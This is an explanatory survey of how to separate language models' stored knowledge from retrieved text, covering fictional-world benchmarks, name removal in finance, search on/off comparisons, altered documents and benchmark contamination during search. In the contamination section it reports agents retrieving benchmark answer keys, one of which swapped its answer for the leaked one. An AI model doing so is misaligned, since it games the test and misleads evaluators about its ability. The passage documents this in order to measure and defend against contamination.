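A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The question may have been too difficult, or the model may have lacked background knowledge that it would normally use. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) address this by building the same world twice, once with real names and once with fictional ones. They took connected facts from Wikidata, renamed the people, places and organisations consistently, and changed the dates. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and because Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote documents about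 the fictional world, and the researchers put the real names back to produce a matching set. Each set has 6,290 documents.

The questions come in pairs too. One asks who gave their name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. The answer is George Vancouver. Its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. Both require the same two steps, but only the real version lets a model use what it knows about Reynolds and Vancouver. Gu and colleagues call the difference in scores the knowledge advantage gap:

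gap = score with real names − score with fictional names

Without documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost 0 on the fictional ones. The near-zero score shows that the models could not guess the fictional answers, so the gap came from what they knew or could infer about the real names.

| What the model received | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Results of one search of the documents | wider by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
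| Results of several searches, with reasoning in between | narrower by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| The right documents, mixed with irrelevant ones | no gap, or higher scores with fictional names |

Prior knowledge therefore helped the models much more with finding the right documents than with reading them. Some of that help came from the search software, which used GPT-5-mini to index the documents and found the right ones less often in the fictional world. So in a test of search, the stored knowledge of the model that indexes the documents can raise the score, even if a different model writes the answer.

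In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When they could see only the links, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and the two Kimi K2 models were about 30 points higher in the real world, and those of the other three were about 20 points higher. Showing them the full pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that already knows Ghent is in Belgium can pick a promising link to Brussels without reading about either city during the task.

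The gap reflects both stored facts and guesses from names. A third version with matched names, such as another Norwegian surname in place of Halvorsen, would separate the two. The gap is also an average over many questions, so it can't show whether a model used prior knowledge for any particular answer.

Other projects generate fictional text from scratch. Gu and colleagues cite the example of PhantomWiki, which produces datasets on demand, and argue that such projects usually lose the complexity of real document collections. Their method keeps that complexity by copying the structure of the real world, so a well-informed model might recognise that Caleb Ardent stands for Hinton. That would rarely help, because the correct answer is usually another fictional name.

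### Real companies with their names removed

Recognition matters more when the answer is a fact about the real world. Finance researchers want to know whether a model could have made money from past news, but the model may remember what a company's shares did next. Many of them therefore remove the company's name from the text.

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They then replaced the company's name and its main products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. To compare the answers, they simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. The table gives the average daily return in hundredths of a percentage point.

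| Headlines | Period | With names | Names removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | within training data | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | within training data | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | after training data | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | after training data | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Within the training period, returns were lower with the names for both sets of headlines, though only the Thomson Reuters difference was statistically significant. They should have been higher if GPT-3.5 had remembered share prices and used them well. Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge of a company distracted the model from the headline. For example, GPT-3.5 judged Pfizer's planned purchase of Allergan to be bad for Allergan's shares, but good when the name was removed. The shares rose 6% at first, and the deal collapsed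 six months later. Knowledge of the collapse may have led the model to give the wrong short-term answer. So a lower score with the name is not evidence that the model has forgotten the events.

#### Recognising the company anyway

Removing a name often leaves other clues. One of Glasserman and Lin's altered headlines still mentions the delay of *Halo Infinite*, a game that many readers would connect with Microsoft.

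*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) measured how often models recognise a disguised company. Four commercial models read 400 items with the names removed and chose the company from four candidates of similar size in the same sector. They were right 62% to 74% of the time. Guessing from how much news each candidate usually receives would have been right 28% of the time. Assuming the models always chose correctly when they recognised the company and were right 28% of the time otherwise, they recognised between 47% and 64% of the companies. They would probably recognise fewer in a test without options, because choosing from four names is easier than naming a company unaided.

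Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked a model directly for past values of economic and financial data. According to the summary in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly, and neither removing names nor telling it not to use information from after a given date prevented this. The model could often work out the company and the date from the rest of the text.

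Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025) developed a more thorough method called entity neutering. A language model removes identifying terms and rewrites the text repeatedly until a separate model can no longer name the company. In more than 500,000 financial news articles treated this way, models identified the company no more often than chance. This is partly because the method only stops rewriting when recognition fails. A later model with more background knowledge might still recognise some of the companies, so an evaluator should repeat the recognition test with the model under study.

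A model can also recognise a company without remembering what happened to it. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) offers a way to tell the difference by having a model complete the sentence "After [date], [company] stock went" for many dates. A model that is about equally confident for every date probably has a general opinion of the company, while one whose confidence varies a lot may remember particular periods.

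#### What removing names costs

Details that identify a company can also help a model understand the text. A plan to cut 10,000 jobs may signal trouble at a struggling retailer but cost control at a profitable technology firm. The two announcements look the same once the name and the number are removed.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured this loss of information on transcripts of earnings calls held after the models' cutoff. GPT-4o-mini estimated from each transcript how likely the company's credit rating was to fall in the next twelve months. It predicted better from the original text than from versions with the identifying details removed, whether by simple placeholders or by entity neutering. The estimates from the altered versions added no significant information to those from the original. The calls and the rating changes both came after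 the cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have done better by remembering the outcomes.

Keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the lost information than keeping place names did. Wu and colleagues also had the model rate ten credit-risk factors and quote its evidence for each. About 41% of the loss arose because the model cited different evidence or none, and about 59% because it judged the same passage differently.

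They found that the original text also predicted share returns better for short news headlines. This conflicts with Glasserman and Lin's result for the training period, but their older study used GPT-3.5, and newer models may be better at using stored information about a company without it making their predictions worse.

A drop in accuracy after removing names can therefore mean that the model has lost its memory of the outcome, useful context, or both. Engelberg and colleagues treat the drop as an upper limit on the effect of memory, which is reasonable if it isn't read as an estimate. An evaluator can measure the effect of lost context by running both versions on documents written some time after the model's cutoff. A model probably remembers few outcomes for a firm as small as Halvorsen, so removing the name could reduce useful context more than it reduces leakage.

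## Comparing answers with and without search

An evaluator can calculate the search gain from a model's total scores with search off and on. Comparing the answers question by question also shows which answers search improved and which it made worse. In this invented example, the evaluator asks 100 questions about firms like Halvorsen.

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 30 | 5 |
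| Wrong without search | 45 | 20 |

The model got 35 questions right without search and 75 with it. The net gain of 40 arises because search corrected 45 answers but made 5 right answers wrong. In those 5 cases, the model perhaps knew where a firm was based and then found a page about another firm with a similar name.

The model got 30 answers right both with and without search, and the table can't show whether it copied them from a page when search was on. So between 45 and 75 of the 75 correct answers with search may rest on retrieved text. Some of the 30 may also be guesses from the firms' names, so they can't all be counted as stored facts.

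### Why one run is too few

A model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Suppose it has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, with or without search. One run in each condition would produce, on average, 36 questions right both times, 24 right only without search, 24 right only with search and 16 wrong both times. An evaluator might wrongly credit search for the 24 questions that were right only with search. The net gain would still be near zero, so chance distorts the four counts more than the difference between the totals.

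Running each question about ten times in each condition gives a success rate for each question instead of a single right or wrong result. A quicker check is to run the questions twice without search and compare the two runs. Any question the model gets right in only one run has changed by chance.

With search on, the model usually writes more text before it answers, and Gekhman and colleagues found that even meaningless filler can help a model recall a fact. Some of the 45 could therefore be facts that the model remembered while it was searching, and repetition doesn't rule this out. To test for this, the evaluator can leave the search tool on but have it return nothing useful.

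### Old facts and recent ones

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compares four models with search off and on. A revised version reports tests from August 2026. The main set has 783 questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. With search on, each model could search up to twice per question or not at all. Kale ran a second set of 288 questions, about recent changes, only with search on.

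| Model | Older facts, search off | Older facts, search on | Recent facts, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |

With search off, the models couldn't answer many of the older questions, even though Kale treats these questions as answerable without retrieval because the facts predate the cutoffs.

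The paper also gives a two-by-two table for each model, covering only the questions on which it searched. Three of the four tables conflict with the overall scores. GPT-5's table, for example, leaves room for at most 365 right answers out of 783 without search, or 47%, when its reported score is 75.5%. The table for Claude Haiku 4.5 does fit:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
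| Right without search | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong without search | 295 | 143 |

These 681 questions divide in almost the same proportions as those in the invented example. Haiku didn't search on the other 102, and its overall score implies that it got about 80 of them right. Of its 585 correct answers with search available, then, about 80 involved no search, 210 can't be assigned to a source, and 295 were right only with search. Between 50% and 86% of its correct answers may depend on retrieved text.

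Haiku was right 79% of the time when it didn't search, 78% after one search and 35% after two. All four models show some decline, which Kale takes as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can harm performance. A better explanation is that the models searched on the harder questions. Haiku got only 36% of the questions in its table right without search, and 74% with it. Comparing searched answers with unsearched ones from a single run will make search look harmful, because the two groups contain different questions.

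With search, Haiku failed to correctly answer 33 of the 243 questions (14%) that it could answer correctly without it. Badly worded searches are one likely cause. When asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" and named Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter. In a sample of wrong answers about older facts, Kale's annotators attributed 50–60% to the wording of the search, depending on the model.

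Very small models can lose a much larger share of their right answers. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Qwen2.5-7B lost 51% of the answers it had previously got right when it received ordinary search results, and 42% when the passages were certain to contain the answer. A question counted as known after one right answer, so some of the losses may be lucky answers that the model couldn't repeat.

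Kale created the 288 recent questions by rewriting older questions in the present tense, such as "Who is the current CEO", and keeping those whose answers had changed. Kale assumed that no model could answer them from its weights, which is probably true of most, since a stored answer would be out of date. But the paper gives the date limit as February 2025 in one place and as the latest of the models' cutoffs in another, so a run with search off would have been a useful check.

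Most of the answers the models missed were available on the web. Kale also switched off each model's built-in search and gave it a summary of the top two Google results for every recent question, and the scores rose to between 85% and 91%. This setup changed the search engine and search terms and removed the model's choice of whether to search, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most. It does show that a low score with search on can be due more to problems with the search than to the model's ability to read what it finds.

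### Whether the model takes up the offer

Turning search on often only allows a model to search, without requiring it to. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when five commercial models search. Half of their 400 multiple-choice questions had widely known answers. The other half asked about details in news stories from November 17 and 18, 2025, dates the researchers believed were after every model's cutoff.

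GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. It answered 38 of those 39 questions correctly, but chose "Not enough information to answer" on 90 of the 152 where it didn't search. Its accuracy on news questions was 39% without the search tool and 42% with it. These totals understate how useful search is to Mistral Small, because the model rarely used it.

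The wording of a question seems to affect whether a model searches. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of the news questions that contained a word or date such as "recent" or "2025", but on 77–82% of those that didn't. For Mistral Small the figures were 34% and 2%. Pathirage and Srijomkwan made this split after seeing the results, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Asking the same question with and without the time word would be a better test. But "Who runs Halvorsen?" and "Who currently runs Halvorsen?" may still lead a model to search at different rates, so an evaluator should use identical wording when comparing answers with and without search, and report how often the model searched.

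Some of the news questions were also easier to guess than their dates suggest. Without search, the models declined many of them but answered 69–79% of the rest correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. One question asked which precious metal had fallen by a stated number of rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi, which a well-informed reader has a good chance of guessing. A question like this can end up in the cell for answers right both times even if the model has never seen the fact.

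The study did not record searches reliably. Its code marked a Gemini 2.5 Flash run as searched whenever the model returned any reply, so it counted all 400 runs as searches. For the other four models, Pathirage and Srijomkwan inferred searches from the structure of the output and never checked their method against the raw responses. They ran each question once per condition, so their results are better evidence about overall search rates than about individual questions.

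### The effect of offering search

If a model rarely searches when search is on, comparing its results with search on and off measures the effect of offering search, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example, with results reported in November 2026 for five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted every task eight times with search over a dated copy of the web and eight times without search.

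Offering search raised the average score by 0.003, on a scale where 1 is the estimated best attainable result, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.018. But the models used search in only 13% of the attempts where it was available. If an unused search tool makes no difference, the whole effect comes from that 13%. Dividing by 0.13 gives an average effect of about 0.02 for attempts that used search, with an interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.14. So the study rules out a large average benefit from offering search, but not a sizeable benefit in the few attempts that used it.

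Comparing attempts in which the models searched with those in which they didn't would have the same problem as Haiku's scores, since a model may search when it is stuck. Cole and colleagues instead told Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work before writing any code on five of the tasks, and gave a comparison group the same instruction without web access. With web access, the models searched in 79 of 80 attempts, and the difference in scores between the groups was 0.000, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.035. This is stronger evidence that search added little, though it covers only two models and five tasks, and the comparison runs took place two days later.

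The researchers also checked whether the ideas that the models found online were new to them. In a wider review of 363 attempts that used the web, 180 retrieved ideas reached the finished work. The same model had used or mentioned 132 of them (73%) in attempts without web access. If a model reads about a method online and then uses it, the log will record a web page as the source, even though the model would often have thought of the method anyway. The model might have produced some of the other 48 ideas in further offline attempts, so they weren't necessarily new to it.

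*OWE-Bench* tests engineering, not knowledge of entities, so the near-zero effect of search on its results is weak evidence about how search would affect a question on Halvorsen's head office. Cole and colleagues think the hard part of their tasks is adapting known methods, and that search mostly supplied details such as the exact syntax of an instruction. A question about a small firm may depend entirely on one fact that is on a web page but not in the model's weights. An evaluator of entity knowledge can still use the check against offline runs, looking in those runs for each fact the model seems to have found online.

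### Questions that models can answer before searching

Before building its own questions, *LiveBrowseComp* examined how models handle existing search tests. Three experiments looked at what models can answer without tools, where their search terms come from, and what happens when the evidence is missing.

In the first, six models answered questions from four benchmarks without any tools. The scores are pass@4, which counts a question as answered if at least one of four attempts is right. MiniMax M2.5's 44.5% on BrowseComp is one of these scores. Across all the models and benchmarks, they ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%.

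Pass@4 is a generous measure. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its chance of passing is

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

A model with a one-in-eight chance of answering each question correctly would average 12.5% on single attempts but score 41% on pass@4. Pass@4 is useful for testing whether the weights can produce an answer at all, but it overstates how often a model would give that answer from memory in one ordinary run.

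Models with similar scores with tools can differ widely without them. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%. Ranked by their scores with tools, the two would look nearly equal at web research, although MiniMax M2.5 could have produced many more of its answers without it.

#### Broad knowledge or memorised answers

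A model with search off might answer a BrowseComp question correctly because it knows a great deal about the world and can fit the clues together, or because it saw the question and its answer in training. *LiveBrowseComp* favours the first explanation and says that the problem goes beyond contamination, since broad knowledge can also solve questions that a model has never seen. That is true, but the closed-book test can't distinguish the two explanations, because it records only whether an answer is right and both predict the same score.

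MiniMax M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, scored more than twice as high without tools as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, although larger models usually store more facts. Exposure to the questions could explain the gap and is worth checking for, but the test settings could also explain it. The researchers turned off thinking for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and did not control it for MiniMax M2.5.

The benchmark's own 335 recent questions can't show whether a model relied on broad knowledge or memorised answers. Both the questions and some of the facts in them are new, so closed-book scores would drop either way. A better test would use newly written questions about old facts. A model with broad knowledge should do about as well on those as on BrowseComp, while one that had memorised the answers should do much worse. An evaluator could also ask about each clue separately. If a model gives the final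 answer but can't identify the people or places behind most of the clues, it has probably seen the answer before.

### Searches that begin with a guess

The second experiment traced the key information in each search request to the place where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the requests used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. The share rose above 60% in the later rounds of a search. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that models mostly search to confirm what they already suspect.

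The measure can't quite support that conclusion. A person solving a hard riddle with a search engine also types in guesses, most of them wrong. If a model looks for a pump maker in Norway because the name sounds Norwegian, its search starts from its own idea, but the answer may still come from the page it finds. A more informative measure would be how often the correct answer appears in the model's reasoning before it appears in any search result, though this still wouldn't separate a memory from a good guess.

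In the same experiment, after a search returned a document that supported the answer, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. So an evaluator who finds the answer in the search results can't assume that the model used it.

### Removing the evidence

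In the third experiment, the researchers left search on but removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. They could do this because BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, has a fixed document collection. The table gives pass@4 scores.

| Model | No search | Search without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
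| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The weights were the same in both conditions, so the models had not lost any knowledge. One explanation is that misleading documents led them away from answers they would otherwise have given. Another is that they still had the right answer as a tentative guess but did not give it without support.

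Part of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% could come from the prompts. Without search, the models were told to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain and to commit to it. With search, the default prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An evaluator could measure the effect of this difference by ending both prompts with the same request for a best guess. It is also unclear whether the two columns cover exactly the same questions, because the paper describes the closed-book scores as results on BrowseComp in one place and on BrowseComp-Plus in another.

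The result suggests that a privacy audit run only with search on could miss personal information. If an auditor removes the only page with a person's address from a document collection, a model may fail to give the address with search on but give it when search is off and the prompt asks for a guess.

Removing the evidence is more useful for questions that a model got right only with search. If the model still answers them correctly when the search returns nothing relevant, it didn't need the retrieved page and may have needed only the extra thinking.

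### Altering the evidence

An evaluator can also change a fact in a document and see which version the model repeats. If every page the model can find has been edited to place Halvorsen in Denmark, a model that answers "Denmark" took the answer from the pages, and one that still answers "Norway" had another source.

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du ran a large test of this kind in October 2026. They took 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and had a language model write short reference articles that state the answers. The model then wrote altered versions, some of which replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The figures for altered articles are averages over three levels of how obvious the change was.

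| Model | No articles | Accurate articles | Altered articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27% |

Qwen3-32B answered 83.1% of the questions correctly on its own and about 30% correctly after reading altered articles. So for at least 53% of the questions, it was right on its own but wrong after reading the articles. An evaluator who took those wrong answers as proof of ignorance would be mistaken about more than half of the test. A model that answers "Denmark" may know that Halvorsen is Norwegian but give the page's answer instead, which is often sensible when a firm could have moved.

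Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than Qwen3-32B without articles, but it lost only about four points when the articles were wrong. With accurate articles, the two models scored almost the same. How far a model follows altered text therefore depends on both what it knows and how it weighs documents against its own answer.

A model keeping its original answer is better evidence that the answer came from another source, but it doesn't show which one. A model can answer some exam questions by reasoning, and it can keep answering "Norway" because of the surname. MMLU questions probably also appear in the models' training data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so some models may have kept a memorised test answer.

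How the evaluator writes the false statement also matters. In a separate set of articles that asserted a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 56% of the time when the contradiction was subtle or obvious, but 41% when it was moderate. A language model created these levels from written instructions and no human readers checked them, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. It is still a good reason to try several false versions of a fact.

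The evaluator also has to control every document the model can find. When the search could also return accurate articles, Qwen3-32B recovered to 81.6%, even though about four in five of the retrieved passages came from various types of altered articles, so a false page about Halvorsen among several true ones would be a weak test.

Combining altered documents with repeated closed-book runs makes the results easier to interpret. In the table, the true answer is Norway, and Denmark is the answer in the altered pages.

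| Usual answer without search | Answer with altered pages | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Norway | The model has the answer from its weights or a guess, and keeps it |
| Norway | Denmark | The model has the answer, but trusts the pages over it |
| Wrong or "I don't know" | Denmark | The pages supplied the answer, and the weights may or may not hold the true one |
| Wrong or "I don't know" | Norway | Something in the pages helped the model recall or infer the true answer |

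Altering the documents can narrow the range in the first example, where between 45 and 75 of the correct answers may have depended on retrieved text. Suppose the evaluator alters the documents for the 30 questions the model got right both times, and the model still gives the true answer on 18 of them. It would have given those 18 answers regardless of the retrieved text, so at most 57 of the 75 depended on it. For the other 12, the model could get the answer with or without the original page, and the test can't show whether it used the page.

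## When search returns the test's own answers

Evaluators can alter the evidence only in a document collection they control. On the open web, a search may return a copy of the test with its answer key. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines search-time contamination as retrieving text that gives clues to a question's answer because the text derives from the test itself. By this definition, Halvorsen's contact page is a legitimate source even though it contains the answer.

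### Test answers on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues looked for copies of tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. In May and June 2025 they ran three Perplexity search agents on three public tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved any web address containing both "huggingface" and the test's name.

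About 3.4% of HLE questions were contaminated for each agent, as were 1.9–4.2% of GPQA questions and 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions. The paper's overall figure of about 3% is too high for SimpleQA, the closest of the three to an entity test. The check misses copies on other sites or under other names. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found the answer in a dataset, and one replaced its own wrong answer with the one it had found.

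On HLE, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. To check whether the contaminated questions were just easier, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Both runs used the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the fall.

Comparing accuracy on contaminated questions with accuracy on the rest can be misleading. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the contaminated questions, but blocking Hugging Face still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them. The copies on Hugging Face had probably helped with questions that were harder to begin with.

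If the 15% means percentage points, contamination through Hugging Face raised the overall HLE score by only about half a point (15 × 0.034).

#### Other search restrictions

To look for leaks elsewhere, Han and colleagues ran the full tests under five search conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could retrieve | Scores on HLE and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | anything | highest |
| Hugging Face blocked | anything else | slightly lower than default |
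| Date limit | pages dated before the test's release | lower than default, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE |
| Only Hugging Face | nothing else | well below the date limit |
| No search | nothing | far below default |

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain, so most of the useful pages were on other sites.

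The drop under the date limit suggests that pages from after a test's release help agents answer it. Some of these pages may be copies or discussions of the test, but others may be ordinary new pages on the same subjects. The filter relies on dates in page metadata, so it could miss pages without them. The drop is therefore a sign of leakage, but its size doesn't measure how much leakage there was.

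### Three grades of leakage

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate three grades of leakage and detect each differently, because a dataset's web address in the search results doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer.

- **Benchmark metadata leakage** means that the search results include addresses that point to the test. A program compares each address with a list of patterns, including Hugging Face, GitHub, exam-preparation sites and the names of the tests.
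- **Question-context leakage** means that a page the agent opens contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length.
- **Explicit answer leakage** means that the page contains both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges this and has to reject pages that only describe a similar question or help someone work out the answer.

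The address patterns include words as common as "test" and "question", so a page about blood tests could count as metadata leakage. The explicit-answer detector is more precise. On the MedQA test, human reviewers agreed with about 95% of its detections (37 of 39). On another test, Medbullets, they agreed with every detection, and the detector found 83% of the cases that people had found. But it flagged only ten search steps in all of Medbullets, so the 83% is based on at most a dozen true cases.

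#### Results on six medical tests

Wang and colleagues mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every search and page visit. The percentages for found answers combine two of their groups, which differ in whether the agent had also found the question without its answer.

| Test | Questions | Test-related address in results | Answer found | Correct when answer found | Score, search off | Score, search on |
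|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 34 (2.7%) | 97% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 42 (7.7%) | 98% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 507 (24.3%) | 95% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 23 (0.9%) | 74% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48% | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 9 (3.0%) | 89% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

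MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, was by far the worst affected. The agent found the answers to almost a quarter of its questions, probably because exam-preparation sites and forums have copied them widely.

Once the agent finds an answer, its accuracy exceeds 95% on only three of the six tests, although the paper says it does so however hard the test. On one of those three, the agent found answers to just three questions. Accuracy is 94.9% on MedMCQA and well below 95% on MedXpertQA. An agent can find the answer and still choose the wrong option, for example because a website lists the options in a different order.

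Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's working answer just before and just after each leak. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 8% to 90% after an explicit answer appeared. Comparing answers to the same question avoids differences in difficulty, but the jump is exaggerated because the comparison counted an agent as wrong if it had not yet stated an answer.

### Where the 4% comes from

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure matches a subtraction on the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.83% overall and 20.78% on the 77 questions with no test-related address in the search results:

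24.83 − 20.78 ≈ 4 points

This subtraction compares all 149 questions with about half of them, and Wang and colleagues assume that such groups are equally difficult. The same subtraction for MedMCQA gives 87.34 − 90.24, or about −3 points, which, taken literally, would mean that contamination lowered the score on the test where the agent found the most answers.

The groups probably differ because an agent searches longer when it is stuck, which gives it more chances to find a copy of the test. On MedMCQA, the agent answered 90% of questions correctly when no test-related address appeared, but only 62% when it found the question without the answer. Finding a question's wording is unlikely to make an agent worse at answering it. More likely, the agent searched for the exact wording when it had no better idea.

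The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 HLE questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong. The rest of the 4-point difference would have to come from leaks that the detector missed, weaker clues, or chance, which is a serious possibility with so few questions.

### Why blocking a page may change little

Commercial agents show less of their search process, so Wang and colleagues manually checked the pages the agents visited. Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search on and 97% with search off.

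The model got only three questions wrong without search, so it must have answered at least 57 of those 60 correctly. Blocking every leaked page would therefore have lowered its score by about three points at most, apart from chance variation between runs.

The 97% could still reflect medical knowledge, memory of the test, or both. MedQA dates from 2020, and developers can collect the websites that reprint its questions as training data. Blocking a site during the test stops the agent from looking up answers there, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from that site in training.

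*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence of the training route. Its researchers gave four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer, and none of it was in the prompt. Differences in spacing and capitals were ignored. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set this way, and the other three models reproduced none. Blocking Hugging Face would not affect what ERNIE had already memorised.

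A model can remember an answer without being able to recite the whole question, so the other three models may still have some contamination. This check also doesn't detect the reworded copies that Spiesberger and colleagues found in training data.

The same doubt applies to Han and colleagues' study, where GPQA scores barely changed across the five search conditions. They conclude that the agents can solve most of the questions without the web. That is plausible, but the scores would also barely change if the agents had memorised the answers.

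Scores with search off are most useful when reported for each question. On MedMCQA, search raised the Tongyi agent's score by about 15 points, and the agent found leaked answers to 507 questions. Those answers could have contributed to the gain only on questions the agent got wrong without search. Wang and colleagues give search-off scores only for whole tests, so it is unclear how many of the 507 the agent could already answer.

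### When the test is about a person or company

Suppose an evaluator publishes a web page of 200 questions about small pump makers, with answers, including one about where Halvorsen Marine Pumps has its head office. A model with search can find that answer on the page, and a later model can learn it in training.

Search is more likely to return a test's own answers when the entity is obscure. A question set about Microsoft adds one page to millions, but one about Halvorsen may be among the few pages that mention the firm, so a search for its name could easily return the answer key. Even without the answers, the questions can reveal facts. A reader who sees "Which city did Halvorsen leave in April 2025?" learns that the firm moved and when.

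The three grades need some changes for a test of this kind:

| What the search returns | Grade in Wang and colleagues' scheme | Meaning in an entity test |
|---|---|---|
| The address of the published question set | benchmark metadata | a warning, so check whether the model opened it |
| The contact page from which the evaluator wrote the question | question context | a legitimate source, and often the one the model should find |
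| The question with its answer key | explicit answer | contamination |

Questions about an entity differ most from a medical exam in the middle row. Wang and colleagues count finding a question's source passage as a shortcut because they want to test reasoning, but a question about Halvorsen's address is meant to test whether the model can find the source.

An evaluator who has to publish a question set could include a few questions about an invented firm, using a name that no real firm has. If a later model can name the firm's supposed founder, it has probably seen the set or a copy of it. Test designers already add marker strings so that developers can recognise test data and remove it from training, but Han and colleagues found that other people had cut the strings from some copies. Questions about a plausible firm are harder to spot, though they only reveal a leak and don't prevent it.

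### Blocking sites

Lists of blocked sites can grow quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 listed 27 address patterns to block when running HLE with search. By September, the list Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 had grown to 73. It includes web archives, a translation service and mirrors of Hugging Face, all of which can show a blocked page under another address.

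Anthropic also has another model read every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if a review confirms that it came from a source about the test. *System Card* reports that a later, improved check on Opus 4.6 found three more cases on HLE. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test in which agents build tools for large sets of tasks, likewise supplemented its blocklist by having a model examine the records of all 60 runs.

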